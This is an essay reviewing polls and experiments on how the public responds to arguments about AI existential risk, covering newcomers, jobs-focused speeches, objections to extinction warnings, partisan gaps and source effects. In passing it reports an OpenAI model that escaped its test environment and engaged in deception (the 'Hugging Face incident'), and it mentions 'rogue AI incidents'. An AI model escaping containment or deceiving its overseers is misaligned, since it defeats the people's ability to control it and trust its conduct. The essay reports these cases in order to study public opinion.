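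The model alone also cannot explain why the experts moved down. It predicts an upward shift whenever the message points to a higher number than the one a person starts with and the person gives the message any positive weight. The experts might have found the objections more informative than the talk, so that the evening as a whole pointed them to a lower number. They might also have expected a better argument from a leading proponent and been disappointed. With two people, the fall could also be chance, which for now seems as good an explanation as any.

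If the model is roughly right, newcomers are also easy to move back. Suppose the two people, now at 62% and 53%, hear a sceptic argue for 10% and add two more considerations each. The newcomer now has seven in total, gives the sceptic a weight of 2/7 and falls by about 15 points, to 47%. The well-read person has 22, gives the sceptic a weight of 1/11 and falls by about 4, to 49%. The newcomer ends up slightly less worried than the well-read person, and less worried than before hearing either side. The newcomers at Harvard grew more confident, which might protect them from this, but nobody followed them up to check. A campaign that measures opinions as people leave an event could be counting changes that don't last.

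Researchers could test whether exposure is the cause. They would give a random half of a group the main arguments to read, wait a week or two, then show everyone the same talk and measure their views before and after it. If prior exposure reduces the effect, the half who had read the arguments should change their views less during the talk. An easier improvement would be to ask people how familiar they are with the arguments before the talk instead of after it.

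### Newcomers outside Harvard

The newcomers at Harvard were unusual. They had heard little about existential risk, but they chose to spend an evening hearing about it, and their starting P(doom) was not noticeably lower than the rest of the audience's, which was about twice the average in the main AI Impacts poll. According to the model, people who start lower have more room to raise their estimates, but they may also be more likely to dismiss the speaker.

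An older study gives some idea of how less committed people react. In April 2023 the Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit that tries to raise awareness of AI risk, recruited 350 Americans through Prolific and showed each one of seven news articles or videos about the dangers of AI. Beforehand, it asked them to name three events that could cause human extinction in the next century. Only 12.3% mentioned AI, so by this rough test most were newcomers. After the article or video, the average estimate of the likelihood that AI would cause extinction rose in all seven groups, by about 4 to 11 points. Concern rose by 0.7 to 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 10.

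Those are big shifts for one news item, and the top of the range is close to the 12 points at Harvard. But this was another before-and-after study, with the same problem of demand effects and only 50 people per item. The Observatory also didn't report separately on the people who had named AI at the start, so its results can't show whether they moved less. Between about 30% and 52% of each group showed greater "awareness" when asked afterwards to list causes of extinction, but that figure means little, because anyone who has just watched a video about AI wiping out humanity can remember to list "AI".

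### How many newcomers are left

Asked before any message, though, the same question is a useful measure of how many people connect AI with extinction without a prompt. The Observatory has repeated it since December 2022, counting anyone who lists AI, robots or computers as aware:

| Survey of Americans | Named AI among three causes of extinction |
|---|---|
| December 2022 | 7% |
| April 2023 | 12% |
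| April 2024 | 15% |
| December 2025 | 24% |
| Later in 2026 | 34% |

The Existential Risk Observatory suspects that the latest rise came from faster AI progress and a summer of heavily covered rogue AI incidents. With 300 people in each of the last two surveys, a ten-point jump would happen by chance only about once in 150 times, so awareness on this measure almost certainly rose. The Observatory doesn't consider the absolute level of 34% very meaningful, because some participants don't take the questions seriously and some contradict themselves.

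Surveys that offer a list of possible causes show lower numbers for AI. In YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a poll of 1,128 Americans that August, 16% chose robots or AI when asked to pick up to three, behind nuclear war (55%), climate change (34%), a pandemic (26%) and an asteroid (22%). A list should raise AI's share by reminding people of it, but it may raise the share for asteroids more. People who answer surveys on Prolific also spend a lot of time online, so they probably think about AI more than most Americans do. If so, the Observatory's trend may be right while its levels are too high. The rise started early in Britain too. In YouGov's *There has been a 10pt increase* (2023), the share choosing AI from a similar list rose from 5% in 2016 to 7% in February 2022 and 17% in 2023.

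Rethink Priorities' *British Public Perception of Existential Risks* (2024) points out that which kind of question is better depends on what one wants to know. Neither kind measures knowledge of the arguments. Someone who writes "robots" because of a film counts as aware, while someone who knows the case for AI risk well but considers nuclear war, pandemics and climate change more likely counts as unaware. A reader raised the second problem in the comments on Existential Risk Observatory's *24% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk*, and the reply was that hardly anyone has three other serious extinction worries. The YouGov figures give this reply some support. Respondents picked only about two causes on average, so many of those who left out AI could have added it.

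Polls that ask directly about the danger find far more worry. About two-thirds of Americans see at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity, according to a poll covered in The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). Similarly, 73% of respondents in the Quinnipiac poll were concerned about human survival. These answers don't show that people know the arguments either. People can easily say they are "somewhat concerned" about something they have never thought through, and 35% of Quinnipiac's respondents chose that answer.

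Nobody knows how many newcomers remain, but surveys allow a rough estimate. In Annenberg's summer survey, 24% of Americans had heard little or nothing about AI of any kind, so they are unlikely to know much about the case for existential risk. The share of newcomers is probably at least that high. A higher estimate comes from the Observatory's latest sample, in which 66% didn't name AI as a cause of extinction. The true share could be higher or lower than 66%, because some of those people will know the arguments and some of the 34% who did name AI won't. On either estimate, tens of millions of American adults are still new to the arguments, even if fewer than in 2023.

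Newcomers may be hard to reach at events like the one at Harvard, where 73 of the 89 people had already heard at least a moderate amount about the arguments. The makeup of the group is also changing. In early 2023 almost everyone was a newcomer, including people who would have been very interested in the subject. A person who has still heard little by late 2026, after months of headlines, probably follows the news less or cares less about technology. The 12-point shift came from people curious enough to attend a talk, so it would be optimistic to expect the same from people who have so far paid no attention.

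## Optimists, pessimists and the undecided

People who have never heard the case for existential risk may have firm opinions about AI, perhaps from using it at work or reading about layoffs. If they accept what fits those opinions and dismiss the rest, a warning will mostly worry people who were already worried, and optimists and pessimists will disagree more. If they respond more to points they hadn't considered, the same warning will change optimists' views most, and the two groups will disagree less. The updating model in the previous section predicts the second outcome, provided the optimists trust the speaker.

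The largest test so far, *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026), is about jobs rather than extinction. Battiston and colleagues surveyed 11,418 adults in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and early November 2024. They first asked everyone to write up to 100 words on how automation and AI are affecting the number, quality and pay of jobs. A language model classified 37% of the answers as pessimistic, 23% as balanced and 11% as optimistic. The remaining 29% expressed no clear view, including those that were gibberish or about something else. A research assistant checked the model's sorting of people's occupations and found it 89% accurate, but Battiston and colleagues mention no such check for opinions.

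Next, the researchers randomly gave people one of three short speeches by an invented politician, or no speech. The optimistic speech promised higher productivity, new jobs and policies to promote AI. The pessimistic one warned of fewer jobs, lower wages and profits going to "tech tycoons", and promised to protect workers. The balanced one called the future uncertain and promised both to promote AI and to protect workers. Because people gave their opinions before they read anything, the speech can't have influenced how the model classified them.

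### What the speeches did on average

Of the people who read no speech, 64% wanted politicians to intervene on automation and AI. The pessimistic speech raised this share by 6.7 percentage points. It also made people 12.1 points more likely to mention job losses when asked for arguments for or against intervention. The balanced speech had smaller effects in the same direction (4.0 and 5.5 points). The optimistic speech lowered demand for intervention by 2.6 points and mentions of job losses by 2.9, and made people 8.3 points more likely to give pro-market arguments.

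The 12.1 points probably overstate the change in people's concerns. Readers couldn't continue until they had correctly answered a question about the speech, and one of the right answers was that AI reduces employment opportunities. Minutes later, they had to think of two arguments about AI policy. Many would have mentioned job losses simply because the subject was fresh in their minds. The yes-or-no question about intervention is less prone to this problem.

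The comprehension question also caused some people to give up, particularly younger, poorer and less educated people. The control group never saw the question, so the people who finished after reading a speech may have been more diligent than the control group. This might explain the odd result that all three speeches, including the optimistic one, slightly raised support for regulation, redistribution and education policies by similar amounts. People could tick as many policies as they liked, and diligent people may tick more. Battiston and colleagues reweighted the data to balance age, education and income, which made their main results slightly stronger but couldn't correct for diligence.

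Comparing the three speeches with each other avoids most of this problem, since all their readers faced the same hurdle. Demand for intervention was 9.3 points higher after the pessimistic speech than after the optimistic one, so what the politician said mattered.

### Who moved

Battiston and colleagues conclude that the speeches mostly weakened people's prior beliefs. They attribute the optimistic speech's effects on demand for intervention and concern about job losses entirely to pessimists. They attribute most of the rise in concern about job losses after the pessimistic and balanced speeches to optimists. Willingness to sign a petition fell after the optimistic and balanced speeches, and people without clear views account for that fall.

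A rough way to check these statements is to divide each average effect by the group's share of the sample. The result is the shift the group would need to produce the effect alone. For optimists, the table uses half of the average effect because that is the least "most" could mean.

| Speech and outcome | Average effect | Group said to account for it | Share of sample | Shift the group would need |
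|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic, demand for intervention | −2.6 points | Pessimists | 37% | −7 points |
| Optimistic, mentions of job losses | −2.9 points | Pessimists | 37% | −8 points |
| Pessimistic, mentions of job losses | +12.1 points | Optimists (most of it) | 11% | at least +54 points |
| Optimistic, willing to sign a petition | −3.0 points | No clear view | 29% | −10 points |
| Balanced, willing to sign a petition | −3.5 points | No clear view | 29% | −12 points |

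The figures for pessimists and for people without clear views are plausible, but the 54-point rise for optimists is not. Only about 30% of the whole sample mentioned job losses, so a rise that large would have made optimists the group most preoccupied with them. More likely, Battiston and colleagues mean that the effect was largest among optimists. If optimists moved by 25 points, for example, they would contribute fewer than 3 points to the overall effect of 12.1. Optimists may be the easiest people to move on this question, but there are so few of them that most of the people a campaign moves will be in other groups.

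Optimists may also have moved most because of a ceiling effect. A pessimist who was going to write about job losses anyway can't register any further increase, and an optimist who reads an optimistic speech is similarly limited in the other direction. The results show that optimists don't simply dismiss a warning, but they don't show that optimists are more open-minded than anyone else. People who give an extreme answer often give a milder one when asked again, but this can't explain the results because the control group would have done the same.

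It's also unclear how general the pattern is. At Harvard, people's starting estimates did not significantly predict how far they moved. In a large study of climate messages, discussed later, people who were already concerned moved more.

Battiston and colleagues found no significant differences by political ideology, knowledge of AI, aversion to risk or country. The country result is doubtful given their figures for each country. The pessimistic speech raised demand for intervention by 10.8 points in Italy, 6.3 in the United States and 2.7 in Germany, and mentions of job losses by 17.3, 11.5 and 7.0. Based on the published standard errors, chance would produce a gap in job-loss mentions as large as the one between Italy and Germany about once in 2,000 times. Even allowing for the many comparisons in the paper, the speech probably had a larger effect in Italy. This could reflect the state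 of the two economies, the translation or how people in each country feel about politicians.

### Petitions

Near the end of the survey, people could sign one of three Change.org petitions, each matching one of the speeches. In the control group, 45% said they would sign one, with 17% choosing the pessimistic petition, 16% the balanced one and 12% the optimistic one.

The pessimistic speech made people more likely to want government action, but it did not significantly change the share willing to sign any petition or the share choosing the pessimistic one. The optimistic and balanced speeches both lowered willingness to sign. Fewer people chose the pessimistic petition after the optimistic speech, and fewer chose the optimistic petition after the balanced speech.

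The paper's subtitle, *Politicizing AI Reduces Mobilization Potential*, is too broad for these results, because two speeches reduced people's willingness to sign but the alarming one did not. Still, the finding about people without clear views is a reason to doubt that a balanced presentation is the safe way to approach them. Perhaps hearing that AI could go either way convinced them that they didn't know enough to sign anything, but the experiment didn't record their reasons.

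About 43% of the whole sample said they would sign a petition, but only around 3% (320 people) signed one on the website. The polling company allowed the link only on the last page, which probably reduced the number of signatures. Of those who signed, 52% chose the balanced petition, 36% the pessimistic one and 12% the optimistic one. Battiston and colleagues couldn't match signatures to speeches, so all the effects above concern what people said they would do.

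They also measured polarisation, using the shares of signers who chose each extreme:

polarisation = 4 × share choosing the optimistic petition × share choosing the pessimistic petition

The polarisation measure is 1 if signers split evenly between the two extremes and 0 if either extreme has no signers. Compared with the control group, polarisation fell by 0.095 after the balanced speech and by 0.037 after the optimistic one, and rose by 0.013 after the pessimistic one. Polarisation can fall without people moving to the middle, since it would also be zero if every signer chose the pessimistic petition.

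However, the speeches increased polarisation among people over 65, people not in work, education or training, people with negative feelings about technology, and people in occupations highly exposed to AI. Among the over-65s, the pessimistic speech raised willingness to sign the pessimistic petition by 7.7 points and willingness to sign any petition by 6.7 points. Among people not in work, education or training, the increases were 5.2 and 5.1 points. That group is too large to consist mainly of jobseekers, so it must include many retired people and overlap heavily with the over-65s.

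With a dozen subgroups, three speeches and four possible answers, some of these results will be flukes, but chance is an unlikely explanation for a rise as large as 7.7 points. It is surprising that a warning about jobs did most to mobilise people who mostly no longer work. Battiston and colleagues think people were reacting to what AI would do to society rather than to themselves. None of the speeches made people significantly more worried about losing their own jobs, which supports this explanation. If it is right, campaigners needn't aim a warning only at the people it describes.

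### Two months later

In December 2024 and January 2025, Battiston and colleagues resurveyed 2,991 of the participants. They found no remaining differences between the groups in demand for intervention (p = 0.80) or in support for any specific policy.

There is little other evidence on how long such effects last, and this result is discouraging. If the four groups were about equal in size, each had roughly 750 people. With groups that large, the original differences would probably have shown up if they had lasted in full, but differences half as large could easily have been missed. Three-quarters of the original participants were also missing from the follow-up. Between the surveys, Donald Trump won the US election and the German government collapsed, which gave people other things to think about.

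About half of the people in the follow-up said they had become politically active on AI or soon would, mostly by talking to family, friends and colleagues. This figure combines all the groups, including people who had read no speech, so it isn't evidence that the speeches worked. People who agree to a second survey about AI are also probably more interested in the subject than those who don't.

Battiston and colleagues suggest that the effects faded because the speeches only brought a subject to mind, which tends to influence people for less time than giving them new information does. The speeches made assertions and promises but contained no evidence. An argument that taught people something might have a longer effect. One speech from a fictional politician is also a weak test of what a campaign could do.

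### Why jobs may be a special case

The speeches did not cover existential risk, which is the biggest obstacle to applying these results to it. In the control group, 66% already expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, which was the pessimistic speech's main claim. Existential risk is less familiar, and someone can be pessimistic about jobs but consider extinction absurd. The subjects also differ in appeal, with messages about jobs and children ranking highest and messages about existential risk lowest in the MaxDiff study by Trippenbach and colleagues.

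Another experiment suggests that people who have thought little about AI are easily swayed in either direction. In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) randomly assigned 2,142 Americans to read a positive text about AI's effect on the environment, a negative one or none. On a scale from −100 to 100, people who read nothing averaged 8.5, close to neutral. The positive text raised the average by 20.5 points and the negative one lowered it by 29.4.

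A fall of 29.4 points is about 15% of the scale, roughly twice the largest effect in the earlier comparison of studies on AI risk. The question was about exactly what the text had described, which makes a large effect easier to get. But the negative text also lowered people's expectations of what AI would do to humanity by 10.5 points, while the positive text had no significant effect on those expectations. Bad news about one aspect of AI may change people's overall view of it more readily than good news does. Comparing the two texts isn't quite fair, as Brodeur and colleagues acknowledge, because the negative one was about AI in general and the positive one was mostly about energy-efficient buildings.

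Texts about catastrophe may also change people's general opinion of AI more than their belief in the catastrophe. In one part of *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026), 97 Americans read excerpts from three articles on the catastrophic risks of AI. Afterward, they had a lower opinion of AI's impact on society and less confidence that testing can make AI safe. The data on AI's impact were about 147,000 times more probable if opinions had changed than if they hadn't. But the results were inconclusive on whether humans might lose control of AI, the question closest to existential risk. Hou and colleagues asked different questions about control before and after the reading, which makes a change harder to detect, and this part of the study had no comparison group. Still, campaigners shouldn't assume that people who turn against AI after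 reading a warning now believe the warning.

### What people who reject extinction warnings say

The optimists in the jobs experiment are not necessarily the people who reject warnings about extinction. To learn more about those people, Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, asked 1,101 Americans in 2023 whether they agreed with the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction and why. The results are in Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*. Of the 342 people who disagreed, many gave more than one reason:

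| Reason for disagreeing | Share of the 342 | What might answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Other problems matter more | 36% | Dropping the comparison with those problems |
| AI won't cause extinction | 23% | Explaining how it could, or discussing other severe harms |
| AI isn't a threat yet | 22% | Recent progress, and the time needed to prepare |
| People will stay in control | 9% | Examples of systems evading control |
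| AI brings benefits | 9% | Pointing out that benefits and risks can coexist |
| AI isn't capable of harm (for example, because it has no feelings) | 5% | Explaining that pursuing a goal requires no feelings |
| The fear comes from science fiction | 3% | Evidence from real systems |

The right-hand column contains guesses, because the study didn't test any replies. Two people also said that AI couldn't cause extinction without a physical body.

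Only 9% of the people who rejected the extinction statement mentioned AI's benefits, and many of those who thought other problems mattered more were not keen on AI at all. One wrote, "I'm not the biggest fan of AI, but its not that serious". A campaign aimed at AI optimists would therefore miss most of the people who reject the statement.

The easiest objections to answer are factual mistakes. Some people said that AI can only do what it is programmed to do. But developers train modern systems on data instead of writing out their behaviour line by line, and an OpenAI model has since escaped its test environment. Others thought AI would need consciousness or emotions to be dangerous, but the usual argument requires only a capable system with the wrong goal. Objections about control, capability and physical bodies came from at most 14% of the people who disagreed, which is the total if nobody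 gave more than one of these reasons, so correcting misunderstandings would not address the most common reasons for disagreeing.

The objection that AI isn't a threat yet depends partly on the date. One person could not get Siri, Apple's voice assistant, to take dictation reliably and concluded that dangerous AI was a long way off. That was reasonable in 2023 but is less convincing now. Another had written a research paper in 1984 about AI destroying humanity, and pointed out that 39 years had passed. A list of new capabilities may not impress someone who has seen such predictions fail for decades. Rethink Priorities was struck by how many people went straight from "AI can't do this now" to "we needn't worry now". Advocates could respond by explaining that safety measures take years to develop and may come too late if work starts only when the danger is obvious.

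It is harder to argue with someone who says that other problems matter more, because that is partly a judgement about values. But the statement may have prompted this objection by listing AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Some people seem to have read "alongside" as "equal to", and they might support action on AI if nobody asked them to rank it. Many also brought up climate change, which the statement leaves out. Among people below the median age of 30, 43% said that other problems mattered more, compared with 28% of those above it. Hoes and Gilardi found that extinction headlines don't reduce concern about AI's near-term harms, but this only partly answers the objection, because the people who raised it were thinking of war and the climate.

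The 23% in the table covers only people who disagreed with the statement and gave doubt that AI could cause extinction as their reason, as David Moss of Rethink Priorities pointed out to a reader. The share of all Americans who have that doubt could be larger. When one of the organisation's earlier surveys asked people directly for the probability of extinction from AI, 13% answered exactly zero, around 30% answered between 0% and 4%, and the median answer was 15%.

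Answering someone's stated objection may also fail to change their mind. Rethink Priorities warns that people may not know why they hold a view and may make up a reason when asked, or may have several reasons and still disagree if one were removed. *Just the Facts* (2026) gives some grounds for hope. It describes experiments in which an AI system argued with people about conspiracy theories they believed. The system was much less persuasive when researchers told it not to use evidence or reasoned counterargument, but telling it to be brief, which halved the length of its replies, made no clear difference. A belief that AI can only follow its programming is open to evidence in much the same way, though a belief that climate change deserves the money more probably isn't.

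## Political party and ideology

An American's party is a poor guide to their views on regulating AI, though it is a good guide to their views on most other regulation. *National AI Toplines* (2025), a poll of 2,257 likely voters by the advocacy group Demand Progress, asked whether people worried more that the government would regulate too much or too little. For business in general, 65% of Democrats and 25% of Republicans worried more about too little regulation, a gap of 40 points. For AI, the figures were 71% and 62%, a gap of 9 points. At least a third of Republicans therefore worried more about too little regulation when asked about AI, but not when asked about business in general.

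### How far apart the parties are

The AI Policy Institute found similar agreement in its June 2026 poll. The off switch mentioned earlier was supported by 88% of Democrats and 83% of Republicans, and 84% of Democrats and 83% of Republicans said companies shouldn't build AI smarter than humans until they can show that they can control it. Democrats were somewhat more likely to feel more concerned than excited about AI (61% to 52%). A University of Massachusetts Amherst poll, covered in the Cobb County Courier's *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue*, found that 60% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans believed AI will threaten the future of humanity.

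The AI Policy Institute conducted the poll for its own use, and the wording of some questions encourages agreement. One asked whether people agreed that there is a serious risk of losing control of AI systems and that Congress should address it, which presents the risk as serious before people give their opinion. When the wording pushes nearly everyone to agree, the results can show only a small gap between parties.

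In the AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026), 73% of Democrats and 56% of Republicans chose a temporary ban on more powerful systems when the only alternative was no regulation. The institute calls the party differences negligible and says the widest was 11 points, on export controls, but its complete results contain wider ones, including this 17-point gap. The poll had about 350 people from each party, so chance could easily produce gaps of up to seven or ten points, judging by the stated margin of error. The 17-point gap is probably real, but the smallest gaps could be somewhat larger or run the other way.

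The gap between the parties varied with the wording of the question. When one question said that White House officials were considering a formal safety review for advanced AI models, 64% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans supported it. When another compared such a review to the one for new drugs, 76% of Democrats and 64% of Republicans were in favor. Mentioning the White House may have put some Democrats off, since Donald Trump was president. Republicans were also more supportive than Democrats (65% to 56%) when the institute described safety testing that the federal government was already doing with AI companies. But the institute didn't assign the wordings at random, and the drug question also made people choose between a formal review and lighter oversight.

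*Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026), a survey of 1,330 adults by the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center, found a larger gap. In February and March 2026, 77% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans said the government had done too little to regulate AI. Respondents were judging the government's record while Trump was president, so some Democrats may have welcomed a chance to criticise him, and some Republicans may have been reluctant to.

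The same survey asked whether Kamala Harris, the Democrat who lost the 2024 election, would have done a better job than Trump on AI regulation. The gap then was 65 points:

| Question | Poll | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support formal review that White House officials are considering | AI Policy Institute | 64% | 66% | −2 |
| Want a guaranteed off switch | AI Policy Institute | 88% | 83% | 5 |
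| Worry about too little regulation of AI | Demand Progress | 71% | 62% | 9 |
| Prefer formal review like that for new drugs | AI Policy Institute | 76% | 64% | 12 |
| Prefer a temporary ban to no regulation | AI Policy Institute | 73% | 56% | 17 |
| Say government has done too little to regulate AI | Annenberg Public Policy Center | 77% | 53% | 24 |
| Say Harris would have regulated AI better than Trump | Annenberg Public Policy Center | 73% | 8% | 65 |

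The last row mostly measures what people think of Harris and Trump, but its gap between the parties was still the narrowest among the eight policy areas in the survey. The gaps on immigration, inflation and the economy were 75 or 76 points. On AI, 22% of people in each party said Harris would have done about the same as Trump, compared with 6% or 7% on immigration.

Political differences were also weak in an international survey. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries, including the United States, China and Germany. People compared pairs of invented AI policies that varied in whether they put safety or innovation first, whether governments or companies were in charge, and whether the rules were national or international. People on the left and right had similar preferences. How risky people thought AI was predicted how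 strongly they supported regulation, but their ideology did not. These results combine all seven countries, so there could still be a political difference within one of them.

These are all baselines, so they don't show that the two parties respond equally to arguments. An argument might persuade half of the Republicans who don't yet want an off switch and none of the Democrats, or the reverse. The best direct evidence is Battiston and colleagues' experiment on jobs, in which the effects of the speeches did not differ significantly by ideology. That result may not apply to arguments about extinction.

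### The same script for conservatives and liberals

Engagious did test messages about catastrophe on both sides in the July and August dial groups described earlier. The idea was to start with problems people already worry about, use the resulting credibility to introduce catastrophic risks, and then argue for regulation.

The July script argued for worrying about catastrophe on the grounds that Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, had warned about it. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't. In the Demand Progress poll, 78% of Democrats and 58% of Republicans distrusted AI companies to give safety enough priority, so greater distrust among conservatives probably doesn't explain the difference. Distrust may make such a warning more persuasive, because an executive who calls his own product dangerous seems to be speaking against his interests.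 Liberals may have taken the warning as an admission and conservatives as hype, but this is a guess.

In August, Engagious replaced the executives in its script with the story of the escaped OpenAI model, which had also engaged in deception. The episode is known as the Hugging Face incident, after a company that hosts AI models. Most participants hadn't heard of it, and many were horrified. Engagious reports that catastrophic risks had sounded like conjecture in July but now seemed plausible, and that the new script worked with men and women of both ideologies.

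Conservatives then accepted government regulation "grudgingly". Because they mistrusted bureaucracy, they preferred specific measures to the idea of "more regulation". These measures included government testing, compulsory reporting of incidents and a way to turn AI off in a crisis. Liberals liked them too, but some expected companies to ignore them or the government to enforce them badly. One woman asked who would regulate the regulators. Many liberals share her doubts. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) reports that Democrats now have less confidence than Republicans in the government's ability to regulate AI. Naming a specific measure may therefore help campaigners with both sides, though they might also need to explain to liberals who would enforce it.

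Conservatives worried more than liberals about other countries, especially China, getting advanced chips. Some conservative men in the dial groups feared that the United States would restrain itself while China carried on, and most of these men favoured a binding international agreement. In the AI Policy Institute poll, only 49% of Republicans supported shared safety standards with other countries, and 33% opposed them. That question included the objection that China would keep developing AI without restrictions. The men in the dial groups may have favoured a binding agreement because it would restrict China too.

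It is tempting to conclude that a real incident persuades conservatives and warnings from executives don't. But the incident wasn't the only change to the script, and what Engagious observed was a total:

change between rounds = effect of the incident + effect of dropping the executives + effect of other rewriting + differences between the people tested + effect of news in between

The other changes to the script could have mattered. Engagious removed a claim that AI is making people dumber, which participants hadn't found compelling because they didn't think it was happening to them. It added a claim that AI is dehumanising, which did much better, slightly more so with liberals. The new script also admitted that AI risk sounds like science fiction, and participants then brought up *2001: A Space Odyssey*, *The Terminator* and *Star Trek*. A script may seem more honest if it raises an objection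 before the listener does, and this could have made the whole case more believable even without the incident.

An experiment could separate the effects of the two main changes by randomly giving people one of four versions of the same script: with the executives, with the incident, with both or with neither. Comparing the versions with and without the incident would show its effect, and doing this separately for conservatives and liberals would show whether it affects one side more. The experiment would need hundreds of people per version, whereas a focus group usually has around ten. Focus group participants also hear each other's reactions, so their opinions aren't independent.

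The July participants supported all six policies in the script whether or not they worried about catastrophic risks. This matches the polls, in which most Republicans support many kinds of safety rules. If this holds generally, campaigners who want conservatives to back safety testing don't have to convince them about extinction first, though people who support a policy without much worry may not work hard for it.

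Another approach is to appeal to conservative values. Castelo and Ward (2021), in *Conservatism predicts aversion to consequential Artificial Intelligence*, tried this to make conservatives more favourable to AI in healthcare, rather than warn them about its risks. They gave 200 self-described conservatives an argument based on either purity, tradition and loyalty or fairness and care. After excluding people who had rushed, they found average support of 6.23 with the conservative argument and 6.26 with the liberal one. In an earlier experiment with people of all views, an argument from purity did no better with conservatives than one from fairness, and did worse with liberals.

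A sample of fewer than 200 people is too small to rule out a modest benefit, and arguing for AI in hospitals is very different from warning about AI risk. Still, the result is a reason to test tailored messages before paying for them. Castelo and Ward suggest that the conservative arguments might have worked better coming from trusted conservatives instead of university researchers.

### The argument and the person making it

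The source of an argument can affect how much it persuades people, regardless of the argument's quality. In the updating model from the section on newcomers, people give more weight to a speaker they consider knowledgeable and honest. A source can also show people where their own side stands, which can change their minds even without an argument. A source from the other side can instead push people away from the position it supports.

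Partisanship affects how people judge even trivial statements. *Epistemic Constitutionalism* (2026) describes a 2018 experiment by Hanel and colleagues in which Democrats and Republicans read sayings with no political content. They agreed more with a saying when they thought it came from a politician in their own party, and less when they thought it came from the other party.

When people are shown a real argument, distrusting its source seems to weaken the effect but not eliminate it. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), a preregistered experiment with 2,144 Americans, a chatbot tried to correct misconceptions about economic policy. Telling people beforehand that the chatbot was biased against their party reduced its persuasive effect by 28%. That is a large reduction for a short warning, but nearly three-quarters of the effect remained.

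To measure a source's effect, researchers need to keep the message the same and randomly vary the name on it. When the source is a politician, the average effect can hide opposite reactions in the two parties. Suppose a Republican senator's endorsement raises support for a policy by 8 points among Republicans and lowers it by 6 among Democrats. If the parties are the same size, average support rises by only 1 point, although the gap between the parties changes by 14.

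The Institute for Family Studies, which opposes federal attempts to block state AI laws, surveyed almost 6,200 people and showed voters quotations about AI from five well-known people without naming them. Pope Leo XIV's statement that AI builders must "cultivate moral discernment" in their work had the most agreement (60%), followed by Republican senator Josh Hawley's statement that AI works against working people and serves a rich elite (44%). Fewer agreed with the three statements more favourable to AI: Altman's on AI speeding up science (38%), White House AI adviser David Sacks's on cutting red tape (35%), and investor Marc Andreessen's that developing AI is a moral obligation (32%).

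Hiding the names was a sensible way to find out which statements people like, but it means the test can't show what effect the names would have had. Hawley's statement might have done better among Republicans, and worse among Democrats, with his name on it. The institute gives these results for voters as a whole, not by party. The statement that engineers should have morals is also much easier to agree with than the statement that AI undermines America. None of the five statements is about extinction or loss of control, so the results provide little evidence about which spokespeople could make those dangers believable.

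Brodeur and colleagues did vary the source. In their experiment on AI and the environment, they told some readers of each text that its claims came from a scientist or a scientific study, and others that they came from a news article. It made hardly any difference:

| Text | Credited to science | Credited to the news |
|---|---|---|
| Positive, effect on expected environmental impact | +20.4 points | +20.7 points |
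| Negative, effect on expected environmental impact | −28.4 points | −30.4 points |

On a scale from −100 to 100, the negative text raised support for stricter environmental rules on AI companies by 7.6 points when it came from a scientist and 3.3 points when it came from the news, but that difference could easily be chance. The source clearly mattered for only one of more than a dozen outcomes, how much people wanted a fridge with AI in it, and chance alone would produce about one such result among that many outcomes.

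The source mattered surprisingly little, given that the control group, before reading anything, rated their trust in information from scientists at 74 out of 100 on average and their trust in the news media at 47. This may be because the labels were only a few words in a text full of precise figures, and the news version was obviously reporting somebody's research.

Neither source belonged to a party, so the experiment doesn't show that a politician's name would be equally harmless. It also doesn't show whether Republicans and Democrats reacted differently. Brodeur and colleagues recorded political ideology but report no results by ideology or party, and they left their planned subgroup analyses for future work. The gap matters because conservatives might trust scientists and journalists less than liberals do, and an average across both groups would hide any resulting difference in their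 reactions.

### Putting a party's name on AI policy

The Demand Progress poll gives a rough idea of how party labels might affect opinions. It first described a bill to stop states from passing their own AI laws, without saying who supported it. 57% of Democrats and 47% of Republicans said states should be allowed to pass such laws, a gap of 10 points. The poll later told respondents that Republicans wanted to put this policy into the annual military funding bill and that Democrats objected, and gave both parties' arguments. This time 65% of Democrats and 32% of Republicans said the policy should be kept out of the bill, a gap of 33 points.

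The two questions differ in much more than their labels. Someone can support state AI laws and still not want a fight over military funding. A later question that named neither party asked whether states should be able to add to a national standard, and still produced a 23-point gap (61% to 38%). People may have remembered the labels, or Republicans may have liked the idea of a single national standard, which the first question hadn't offered.

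The Institute for Family Studies ran a randomised experiment with party labels. It asked people whether a candidate's position would make them more or less likely to vote for that candidate in their district. Each person saw one of six combinations of party and position, chosen at random. The candidate supported making AI companies liable for harm to children, limiting state AI laws, or speeding up permits for the power plants that data centres need.

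Trump and Harris voters both favoured candidates who would hold companies liable for harming children, and each group responded strongly when the candidate came from its own party. Republican voters were divided over Republican candidates who supported limiting state laws. In the 17 states where Trump did best, they turned against these candidates, as did Democratic voters. In the states where he did worst, Republican voters tended to favour them. A national average for Republicans can therefore hide opposite reactions.

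People asked whether they are "more likely" to vote for someone may express party loyalty instead. A Trump voter, for example, may say "more likely" about any Republican. Random assignment helps because this loyalty should raise the answers about equally for each position, and so mostly cancel out when researchers compare positions. The institute itself advises treating the reported vote changes with caution.

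The experiment also measures how a position on AI affects people's opinions of a candidate, whereas a campaigner would usually want to know whether a candidate can change people's minds about AI. Testing this would require showing everyone the same AI policy and telling them, at random, that Republicans, Democrats, both or neither support it. Such an experiment would be cheap, but published examples on AI are hard to find.

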